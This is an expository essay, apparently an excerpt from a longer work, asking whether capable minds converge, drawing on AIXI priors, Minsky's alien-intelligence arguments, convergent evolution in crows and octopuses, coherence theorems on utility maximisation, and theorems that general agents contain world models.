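The constant is the length of a translator that lets U run V's programs, and the same translator works for every string. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a sequence follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for it. Changing the reference machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors. The limit could be in the millions if the translator is long, but two reasoners with different reference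 machines will eventually make the same predictions about any such sequence.

This agreement can disappear when the reasoners have to act. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that applies the simplicity prior to its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky called AIXI "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power because he thought it couldn't recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who had worked on AIXI with Hutter, asked Yudkowsky for a proof in the comments. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI can fail in a different way.

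Suppose AIXI has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.1, and the right one, which it has never tried, always gives a reward of 1, the highest possible. We can choose a reference machine that assigns a very short program to the hypothesis that the world is as it seems while the agent pulls the left lever, but that if it ever pulls the right one, it will never get any reward again. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".

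Suppose the hell hypothesis starts with a hundred times as much weight as all the others together. As long as AIXI pulls the left lever, all the hypotheses predict the same observations, so the probability of the hell hypothesis stays at 100/101. Pulling the right lever therefore has an expected reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.01, which is less than the left lever's 0.1. So AIXI pulls the left lever forever and never discovers its mistake.

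Leike and Hutter prove that a "dogmatic prior" of this kind exists for any way of behaving that a computer could follow. AIXI will keep behaving that way unless it expects the rewards to fall almost to zero. If the behaviour is to guess only a third of the digits in a sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin. They also describe an "indifference prior", which makes an AIXI with a fixed lifespan expect the same results whatever it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from doing anything.

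One standard mathematical measure of intelligence also depends on the reference machine, so we can't simply dismiss these agents as unintelligent. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the top score if its own reference machine determines what counts as simple. With other reference machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

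Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine wouldn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the standard, and short translators don't exclude dogmatic machines. The dogmatic machine in the lever example needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

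AIXI could also escape by sometimes trying the right lever, since it would soon learn that the hell hypothesis was false. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores this way, and whatever the reference machine, its results come close on average to the best still available to it. But if the hell hypothesis were true, the agent would lose everything with a single pull. Leike and Hutter say that such exploration can be extremely harmful or dangerous, so refusing to explore isn't obviously irrational. The danger disappears in environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. There, an agent that plans far enough ahead will eventually do as well as possible even without extra exploration.

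These results support Yudkowsky's claim better than his count does. A dogmatic AIXI needs no gray man, since it follows Bayes's rule perfectly and takes the action it estimates to be best. It needn't be stupid in any ordinary sense either, since it could do excellent science while never opening a green door. But somebody has to choose the prior to produce this behaviour, and the proofs don't show that such minds are likely to arise.

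### Mathematics, science and objectivity

Many people took Yudkowsky's claim about arguments to be mainly about morality. Chris Hallquist replied in 2013 that it applies equally to mathematics and science. Some possible minds don't infer Z from "A" and "if A, then Z", some expect every pattern to break, and some never learn from experience. Hallquist admitted that such minds probably wouldn't evolve or survive for long. He found it easier to imagine a mind that generally copes well but can't change its view on one question, such as a creationist who would believe the Earth is only a few thousand years old whatever the evidence. The scientist who avoids green doors is another such mind.

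The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, whatever a creationist believes. Hallquist concluded that the lack of an argument that convinces everyone doesn't make morality a matter of opinion, just as it doesn't make geology one. Frege had made a similar point about logic. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky adds that objectivity can't depend on persuading an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness", who starts with no assumptions. He says that a mind without any assumptions would be a rock.

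If Hallquist is right, one argument against moral facts fails, but this gives no reason to believe in them. Geology and morality may also differ in whether their arguments can convince all capable minds. Some of Hallquist's readers thought "universally compelling" should mean convincing to every sufficiently sane or intelligent mind. Others objected that this definition is circular if being sane means accepting the arguments we accept.

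We avoid circularity if we judge a mind's capability by the problems it can solve. A mind that is wrong about the age of rocks will tend to do badly when it looks for oil, which gives it a reason to reconsider. It is much less clear that a mind indifferent to suffering would do badly at anything it was trying to do. According to the orthogonality thesis, it need not, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any aim.

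## Whether shared problems lead to shared ways of thinking

An alien looking for oil has to find the same kinds of rock as a human geologist. If only a few methods work well, the two may come to think alike even though no argument could force them to. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that aliens capable of building spaceships would think enough like us for us to talk to them, provided they were willing to cooperate. Their willingness is an assumption about their aims, while his arguments, which he called "very weak", concern their concepts and methods.

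Minsky's economy argument is that any mind with limited space, time and materials will need symbols for objects, causes and goals. His sparseness argument is that minds searching through simple ideas will find the same few first, because no other ideas that simple do the same job.

Minsky took intelligence to be the ability to solve hard problems quickly. Coral animals build larger structures than the pharaohs did, but they can't solve new kinds of problems. He estimated that evolution needed about a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. His claim therefore covers capable minds, and mainly those that evolve.

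### The economy argument

A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, has about a quadrillion possible combinations. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never see the same one twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. It would do better to group features that tend to stay together, such as the colour, shape and smell of a fruit, because it could then recognise the fruit somewhere new. Minsky called such a group an object.

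The creature must also learn what its actions will change. If every feature of its situation affected every other, it would have to learn a separate result for each combination of features. Minsky thought the only solution was to divide the situation into parts so that the effects of an action mostly stay within one part. A cause, in his sense, is a feature that helps to predict which actions will bring about a result.

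Minsky based his account of goals on the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon developed in the late 1950s. The program compares the present situation with the desired one, picks a difference and looks for an action that would reduce it. If it can't yet take that action, making the action possible becomes a new goal. For example, someone who wants to be in another city needs to take a train, so she needs to get to the station, so she needs a taxi. Minsky admitted that he couldn't prove that every intelligent problem-solver works this way, but he knew of no other idea as powerful.

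He added that a general intelligence must be able to treat a whole thought as one part of another, as in "she doubts that he knows the bridge is unsafe". It can then use the same mental processes to think about its thoughts as it uses to think about physical objects.

Minsky considered the objection that aliens might perceive a scene as a whole, without dividing it into things. He replied that brains need food and add weight, so it is efficient to apply the same machinery to one part of a problem after another. A memory that worked like a hologram could easily detect whether one picture contained a copy of another, but it could not easily detect whether a picture contained two parts in a certain relation, such as one above the other.

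The economy argument makes a good case that capable minds must group features somehow, but it doesn't show that they must group them into our kinds of objects. Suppose two stones fall into a pond and a creature wants to predict the height of the water at 50 points. It can work out each set of ripples separately and add the results, which lets it use one method twice, as Minsky recommends. But the objects it reasons about are sets of ripples, which, unlike stones, can occupy the same place at the same time.

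Minsky could answer that ripples count as objects too, since his object-symbols can also stand for processes and ideas. In that case he has argued that minds will share a method, using symbols for reusable parts, but has left open what those parts are. His evidence from grammar doesn't settle this. He noticed that English speakers say "it" will rain, as though someone were responsible, and suggested that our brains have special machinery for finding causes. But Spanish speakers just say "llueve", and in any case we can't infer what other minds need from human grammar.

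### The search through small Turing machines

For the sparseness argument, Minsky set out to explore all possible computer programs by writing down Turing machines one by one. He examined the first few thousand with his student Daniel Bobrow. Some of the machines just stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. Minsky called them A-machines and saw in them the beginnings of arithmetic. He thought any machine that counted in a similar but different way would be so much more complicated that a mind would find many A-machines first.

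Minsky explained this by the scarcity of small sets of rules. There are only 4,096 strings of twelve bits, so twelve-bit programs can produce at most 4,096 different results, but there are 2^100 strings of a hundred bits. If we change one digit of a hundred-bit string that some twelve-bit program produces, another twelve-bit program is very unlikely to produce the altered string. Simple rules therefore tend to produce results that we can't alter slightly without making the rules much longer. Minsky concluded that when two simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical.

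Arithmetic was his main example. Suppose we try to leave out the number 4 and count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Two plus two is now 5, so 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. If we repair the other sums in the same way, 5 plus 5 is 9. We have only renamed the numbers, so that "5" now means four.

Minsky also tried making two numbers equal. If 139 and 145 are the same, we can subtract 139 from both and find that 6 equals 0, so 4 plus 5 equals 3. He thought such systems were useless for keeping track of real things. But we use such a system for the days of the week, where seven days count as zero and five days after Saturday is Thursday. A system without subtraction can be even simpler. In "one, two, three, many", many plus one is still many, which is consistent and often good enough.

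As a schoolboy he spent days looking for numbers with a third sign besides plus and minus, and concluded that none exist. He was wrong by his own standard, since he says that the complex numbers have essentially four signs, which correspond to four directions on a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart also work, if one step in each direction brings you back to where you started. The nineteenth-century mathematician Gotthold Eisenstein studied the whole-number version of this system. It is more complicated than ordinary arithmetic, as we would expect from the sparseness principle, but its existence shows that failing to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

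The result of the search also depends on the notation. A Turing machine writes on one square at a time, so making a string longer is nearly the simplest thing it can do without stopping or looping. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) examines a different notation, in which a row of black and white cells all change at once. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours', which allows 256 rules. Under one rule, a cell turns black if any of the three is black, so a single black cell grows into a longer and longer row, much as in an A-machine. Under another, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. With black as 1 and white as 0, the first four rows are 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101, and the rows below them form nested triangles.

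Something like counting therefore appears early in both notations, which supports Minsky, but in Wolfram's other interesting things appear too. The invariance theorem doesn't show that ideas appear in the same order in every notation, because it only limits how many bits a change of notation adds to each program. A translator between two notations can easily be longer than twelve bits, which is enough to number Minsky's first few thousand machines, so an idea that comes first in one notation could come very late in another.

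Extending the argument from arithmetic to causes and goals is harder still, and Minsky only said he suspected that it could be done. Arithmetic is rigid because changing one sum forces us to change the others. Causes aren't rigid in this way. After a fire, the police may blame a dropped cigarette, an engineer the missing sprinklers and a chemist the oxygen in the air. Each of them has picked a factor that helps to predict or prevent fires, and nobody has to revise the rest of their beliefs to accept another's answer. (Some theorems about capable agents try to establish more about causes.)

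Minsky said his arguments might apply only to relatively early stages of a mind's growth, when it still cares about survival, communication and control of the physical world. We might not understand what older aliens regard as important, although they might still keep accounts of space and time that we could recognise. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, because they can vary in many ways.

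### Rescher's alien sciences

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, published in the same 1985 volume as Minsky's contribution, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that we should expect alien science to differ from ours. He treats science as an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so it depends on their bodies, senses and societies as well as on the world. Rescher develops the argument with many examples in *The Realm of Facts* (2020). He holds that aliens have a science if they are trying to explain, predict and control nature, whether or not their theories resemble ours.

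Other intelligent beings might develop different mathematics. Creatures like jellyfish in a soupy sea would meet few solid objects, so they might compare amounts without using numbers, and their geometry might describe how things connect instead of how big they are. They might also ask different questions. Porpoises could develop a sophisticated theory of moving water and have no science of crystals, and mole-like beings might never think of optics. Their concepts might differ too, as concepts have in human medicine. The ancient physician Galen explained disease by the balance of fluids in the body, while Louis Pasteur explained it by bacteria, which had no place in Galen's theory.

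The jellyfish example directly challenges Minsky's argument, because a mind might discover counting early but drop it as useless. The example isn't wholly convincing, though, since even in the sea there are days, young and rivals to count.

Rescher also attacks the "one world, one science" argument. The physicist Edward Purcell had written that we share mathematics, physics and astronomy with aliens. Rescher answers that studying the same thing doesn't guarantee having the same ideas about it, since a botanist, a painter and a woodcarver see different things in the same piece of driftwood. He considers the reply that common problems lead to common solutions, but denies that aliens share our problem, because they live in a different environment with different resources. He accepts that they would get the same answer as us if they asked exactly the same question about nature, but says they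 may never ask it.

He is right that the questions could differ, but his examples don't fully support his conclusion. The botanist and the woodcarver don't contradict each other, and either could learn what the other knows. Galen's medicine was not as good as Pasteur's, and doctors abandoned it partly because bacteria explained infections much better. Our science can also go beyond our senses. Nobody can see radio waves, yet people built receivers. Mole-like beings who wondered why the ground grew warm every day would have a reason to investigate the sun.

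Sciences might therefore become more alike as they grow. Munévar writes in *Extraterrestrial Human Science* that many supporters of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence assume this, presumably because a wider science has to deal with features found throughout the universe. Minsky expected minds to become less alike as they advanced. Both could be right, if physics leaves fewer and fewer workable theories while growing power gives a mind more freedom to choose its concerns.

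The book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* separates some of these possibilities. In *The Extended Drake Equation*, Whiteson and Warner start with the number of alien civilisations in the galaxy that can communicate, then multiply it by the fractions that do experimental science, can reach a mutual understanding with us, ask similar questions and get similar answers. If each fraction were a half, one civilisation in sixteen would be left. Nobody knows the real fractions. Rescher's argument mainly concerns the fraction that asks similar questions.

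Even minds that share some answers might not be able to talk about much else. Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, discusses the novelist Stanisław Lem, who mocked what he called the myth of our cognitive universality. In Lem's *His Master's Voice*, scientists study a signal from space and never find out whether it is a message. Simons observes that recognising prime numbers is a long way from talking about daily life, as encounters between human cultures show. Minsky hoped conversation could move from arithmetic to trade, but he based this step only on an intuition that the ideas involved are simple enough.

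### Crows and apes

Evolution on Earth is a test of whether similar problems produce similar minds. In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at the same feature. The thylacine, an extinct Australian predator, looked and lived like a coyote but was more closely related to a kangaroo. In Quanta Magazine's *Arik Kershenbaum on Why Alien Life May Be Like Life on Earth* (2021), the zoologist says he expects the physical constraints behind such cases to operate throughout the universe. An article in Nautilus by Daniel Oberhaus compares Minsky's argument with a similar claim about bodies by the astrobiologist Charles Cockell. Oberhaus adds that luck also matters, since the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago happened to hit one of the few places where the rocks held enough sulphur and hydrocarbons to fill the atmosphere with soot.

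Crows and apes are the best-known case of convergence in intelligence. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull grubs out of holes. In 2002, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that a captive crow called Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Can Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) tested self-control in birds by placing food in a transparent cylinder, which the birds had to reach by going round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. Ravens did about as well as great apes.

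The brains of birds and mammals look quite different. In mammals, much of perceiving and planning takes place in the cortex, a sheet with six layers of cells. Birds have no such sheet. Most of the neurons in the corresponding part of their forebrain, the pallium, form clusters, and the neurons are tiny. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that a raven's pallium contains slightly over a billion neurons, about as many as the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs more than three times as much.

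Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder (2015) found a closer similarity between crows and monkeys. They trained crows to judge whether two displays had the same number of dots. Some of the crows' neurons responded most strongly to one particular number, and less strongly the further the number of dots was from it. Neurons tuned to larger numbers were less precise. Researchers had already found the same pattern in monkeys.

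Crows and monkeys estimate numbers, and they confuse neighbouring numbers more often as the numbers get bigger. This supports Minsky's expectation that number is easy to find, but it counts against his claim that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated, because evolution has produced a simple, useful ability that resembles arithmetic but differs from it.

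Minds that solve the same problem may also use different methods. Christian Rutz and colleagues (2016) found that wild-caught New Caledonian crows often bend their twig tools, so Betty may have relied partly on habit. Crows can also pull up meat hanging on a string. When Alex Taylor and colleagues (2010) restricted what inexperienced birds could see while they pulled, the birds did much worse. This failure, the kind of evidence Marr advised researchers to use, suggests that the birds keep pulling because they see the meat getting closer, without having worked out the solution in advance.

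Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined how far bird and mammal brains evolved separately. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues recorded when and where neurons form in the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. They found that circuits with similar roles in processing sights and sounds are built from neurons that form at different times and in different regions. They concluded that birds and mammals had probably evolved these circuits independently.

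The other two papers show what the lineages still share. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared gene activity in individual brain cells and found that birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron (which quieten other neurons), while many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and found a similar mixture, including resemblances between some excitatory neurons in birds and mammals. Similar circuits seem to have evolved twice, largely from inherited components.

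### Octopuses

Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 550 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. Yet octopuses can learn mazes and open jars. Julian Finn and colleagues (2009) watched some in Indonesia carry coconut shell halves across the seabed and later assemble them into a shelter.

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. German Sumbre and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between an arm and the brain and then stimulated the arm. It still extended normally, so the arm's own neurons must contain the program for this movement. The brain can also guide an arm using vision. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) built a transparent maze in which an octopus had to guide one arm to food by sight, and most of the animals learned to do so.

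An octopus arm can bend anywhere, but Sumbre's team found that when the animal brings food to its mouth, the arm stiffens into segments with temporary joints, including something like an elbow. To place this elbow, one wave of muscle activity travels up the arm from the food and another travels down from the base, and the arm bends where they meet. The shared problem of bringing food to the mouth has led to broadly similar solutions in humans and octopuses. The procedures are completely different, though, because an octopus computes the position of its elbow each time, while a human elbow is fixed.

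### Which convergences count as independent?

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould suggested that if we could replay the history of life, it would turn out very differently each time. Convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, seems to refute him, but in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Rachell Powell (published as Russell Powell) argues that many convergences aren't good replays. If two lineages inherited the same developmental machinery, it may have steered both towards the same outcome. Their similarity then shows what that machinery tends to produce, and life elsewhere may not have it.

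Eyes show why it is hard to tell whether a shared problem alone led to a shared solution. Octopuses and humans have eyes that work like cameras, though their common ancestor had at most very simple ones. The camera design may have evolved separately in each, but both inherited a way of starting to build an eye, which depends on versions of the same gene, Pax6.

By this standard, crows and apes are only partly independent, because they inherited a pallium, many kinds of neurons and the ability to learn from rewards. The octopus is a better test because its lineage split from ours before any of the brain structures shared by crows and apes evolved. But all three inherited neurons and many of the chemicals that carry signals between them.

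Powell argues that basic minds, with brains that combine sensory information into a picture of the surroundings, evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in octopuses and their relatives. This makes it plausible that such minds would evolve again. Powell is much more doubtful that a culture like ours would, in which each generation improves on the techniques of the last and eventually develops technology as advanced as spaceships. Such a culture has evolved in only one lineage on Earth.

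### What one planet can show

Suppose we find some feature, such as a memory for places, in all three of the lineages that Powell counts. Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of finding it in the next lineage at 4/5. But the rule assumes that the next lineage comes from the same population as the first three, and an alien lineage comes from a different one. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, points out that convergent evolution on Earth took place in a shared environment, which must have strongly influenced the results. Every animal we have studied lives with the same gravity and much the same chemistry, and most have other animals to catch or avoid.

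We can learn more from one planet about what a mind doesn't need than about what it does. If ravens plan and solve new problems, for example, those abilities don't require a six-layered cortex. A sceptic can still object that ravens aren't intelligent enough to count, since no bird has developed advanced technology.

We know of only one species with human-level intelligence, and that sample is biased because any species able to ask how often such intelligence evolves will find at least one example on its own planet, even if it was an extraordinary fluke. Crows and octopuses are better evidence about the lesser abilities they have, because we could have existed without those animals.

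All these animals also come from natural selection, which rewards survival and reproduction. Artificial neural networks are a partly separate test of whether methods converge. Their designers can choose what to reward, so animals' shared goals of finding food and staying alive are weak evidence of what a machine would pursue.

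## What theorems require of any capable agent

A theorem covers every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents that have never existed, whereas studying animals can only suggest what capable minds have in common. Some theorems concern coherence, which means not holding beliefs or preferences that together guarantee an avoidable loss. If capable minds avoid such losses, they share some standards, whatever their bodies and histories. Other theorems concern what an agent must know about its surroundings to succeed at many tasks.

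### Dutch books

Suppose Ann is 60% sure it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure it won't. A ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains is worth 0.60 to her, and so is a ticket that pays 1.00 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she gets 1.00 back and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If she were only 40% sure of each, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 0.80 and collect 1.00. He can't profit either way if her two probabilities add up to 100%.

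A bookmaker can also exploit someone who revises her beliefs badly. Suppose Ann thinks there is an even chance of a cloudy morning, and that clouds would make rain 80% likely. But if she saw clouds, she would put the chance of rain at only 60%. Tonight the bookmaker charges her 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and promises a refund if the morning is clear. He also bets her 0.10 at even odds that the morning will be clear. If it is clear, she gets her refund but loses the bet. If it is cloudy, she wins the bet, but he buys the ticket back for 0.60, which she now considers fair, so she loses 0.20 on the ticket. She ends up 0.10 poorer either way.

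Thornley (2023) states in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone if and only if her beliefs break the rules of probability or she revises them by some method other than conditionalization, the standard form of Bayes's rule.

Ann could refuse to bet. The philosopher David Lewis replied that the loss matters only as a sign of inconsistency. The two tickets together are certain to pay 1.00, so owning both is as good as owning 1.00, yet she values them at 1.20. Valuing the same thing in two ways is much like believing a contradiction, and a mind that never gambles could make the same mistake. Coherence doesn't determine anyone's prior, so all three reasoners with the barrel of balls meet this standard.

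### Money pumps

Preferences can be incoherent too. Suppose Ben compares flats by rent, size and commute, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three.

| Flat | Rent | Size | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

His rule makes him prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though it sounds sensible. If he lives in A, he will pay a small fee to move to C, another to move to B and a third to move back to A, so he loses three fees and ends up where he started.

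Ben might foresee the whole series of offers and refuse the first one. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore requires a money-pump argument to show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something he could have kept for free, even though he knew in advance what choices he would face. Philosophers have designed more elaborate series of offers to exploit people who look ahead.

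### The expected utility theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries. A lottery, in their sense, is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. In its usual modern form, the theorem assumes four things about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
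- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

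Her preferences meet these conditions if and only if we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

Suppose she prefers the mountains to the seaside, and the seaside to staying home. We can give the mountains a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she finds a guaranteed trip to the seaside exactly as good as a 70% chance of the mountains and a 30% chance of staying home, the seaside gets a utility of 0.7. She must then prefer a 40% chance of the mountains to a 50% chance of the seaside, if she stays home otherwise, because 0.4 is more than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

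People often break these conditions. The economist Maurice Allais described an example in 1953. Many people would rather have a million for certain than a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of a million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair. By independence, this shouldn't change anyone's preference, and no set of utilities fits both choices. An alien that always maximised expected utility would therefore reason differently from most humans.

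The theorem also allows almost any aims. Someone who hated mountains and loved staying at home could satisfy all four conditions, and so could an agent that cared only about the number of pebbles on a beach.

### Must a capable agent be coherent?

Some AI researchers have argued that a sufficiently advanced agent won't let anyone exploit it and will therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility. Thornley objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. It shows only what follows if an agent meets the four conditions. To show that a capable agent will meet them, we need a money-pump argument for each condition, and those arguments depend on further assumptions.

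Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. This isn't a sign of stupidity, since the two things may just be hard to compare.

In the usual money pump, such a person can take the egg with the dollar, or pass it up and then choose between the album and the egg alone. She has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so she might pass up the first offer and then take the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she passes up the egg with the dollar, she then takes the album. She doesn't prefer the egg alone to the album, so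 the policy never makes her act against her preferences. Thornley shows that the policy works for any agent whose strict preferences are transitive and who can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to her.

A defender of completeness can reply that this woman appears to rank the album at least as high as the egg with the dollar. This is true of a single series of choices. But suppose an exact copy of her has to choose between the album and the egg alone, and takes the egg. A ranking that fitted both women would have to put the egg at least as high as the album, and the album at least as high as the egg with the dollar. It would therefore put the egg at least as high as the egg with the dollar, although both women prefer to have the dollar. Their preferences are incomplete, and nobody can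 exploit the women.

The philosopher Adam Bales accepts that there is an exploitation argument for completeness but points out that nobody has found one for continuity. The nearest case is an agent who would pay a penny to avoid any chance, however tiny, of some terrible outcome. That may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that capable agents would make themselves perfectly coherent. Someone with a flaw in their preferences loses nothing unless another person knows about it and has the right things to trade. Perfect coherence takes a great deal of computation, which the agent might do better to use for understanding the stock market. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, if three directors rank three plans the way Ben's three criteria rank the flats, yet companies with such boards survive fierce competition. Bales thinks pressure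 to be competent will push agents closer to coherence, especially where exploitation is a serious risk, but may not make them perfectly coherent.

Even perfect coherence may not reveal much about how an agent behaves. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the AI researcher Rohin Shah as arguing that maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect maximiser if we give a utility of 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. Ben can use the same defence. If he values living in A after a tour of C and B more than never having left A, he got what he wanted for his three fees.

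*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against him. Plausibly, an agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes will get more of what it wants if it stops giving up resources in trades that return it to where it started. Evolution, or training that rewards results, will tend to eliminate agents that keep making such trades. But these replies assume that the agent cares about where it ends up, or that some process selects for such agents. The processes that produce minds, rather than the theorem, therefore give good reason to expect goals in most minds likely to arise. Predicting that such agents would seek power requires further premises about their goals.

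### From good regulators to world models

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator keeps something else steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If the title were right, every mind that controlled part of its surroundings would have to contain a model of that part.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its results as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby counted this pairing of states with actions as a model, even though it may pair every state with the same action. By that definition, a valve stuck half open is a model of the weather if it keeps the water level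 in a tank steady in all weather.

Richens and colleagues set a harder test for the agent. Its world has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening the door, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. We call the agent competent at depth *n* if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a δ of 0.

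Anyone who can see how such an agent chooses can work out roughly what its actions do. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We ask it to push the door ten times, shutting it again whenever it opens, and to commit beforehand to the door opening either at most six times or more than six times. "More than six" has a 65% chance, so a good agent chooses it. If we replace six with seven, "at most seven" becomes the better choice, with a 62% chance. We can infer from this switch that about seven pushes in ten succeed. Repeating this for every state and action gives us a world model, which here means a table of how likely each action is to lead to each result.

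If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* is our estimate of it, then

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The largest possible error shrinks with the square root of the depth and grows as the agent gets worse at its goals. Suppose the agent always has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success. We can then estimate the door's 70% to within about 7 percentage points at a depth of 101, and to within 0.7 at a depth of 10,001. At the greater depth, an agent with only 10% of the best possible chance would still let us estimate it to within about 2 points. But if something happens once in a thousand tries, the error at a depth of 101 could be nearly five times the probability itself, so two competent agents could disagree badly about rare disasters.

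Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents they had trained in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell with depth at the rate the theorem predicts.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model. To choose between two doors, for example, it has to know which is more likely to open on the next push, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

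Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents must learn a model of the world, which Brooks had hoped his robots could do without. This is right if a model is information that we could extract from the agent's behaviour. But by that definition a vast lookup table like Block's would also have a model, if somebody had filled in the right action for every goal and situation. They acknowledge that they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and proposes training language models to predict how their environments will respond. This may be good engineering, but the theorem is a weak argument for it, because it implies that an equally capable agent trained another way would also have a model.

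The theorem also assumes a fixed list of states and an agent that is good at goals we state in those terms, so it can't show that a mind with other concepts would come to share ours. It also requires the agent to know little about causes. Suppose that whenever a pan burns, smoke and the sound of an alarm fill the kitchen at the same moment. To plan a quiet evening, an agent needs to know that burning the pan leads to both, but it doesn't need to know whether the smoke set off the alarm or the alarm made the smoke. It does need to know which caused which once somebody has taken out the alarm's battery. Richens and his colleague Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

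### What an agent has to remember

Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both kinds of agent. An agent can't avoid learning about its world by randomising, although the model that can be recovered from its choices is then less accurate, and the proof requires δ to be less than a half. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds even if the agent is good only at those goals of a given depth that offer just two alternative sequences.

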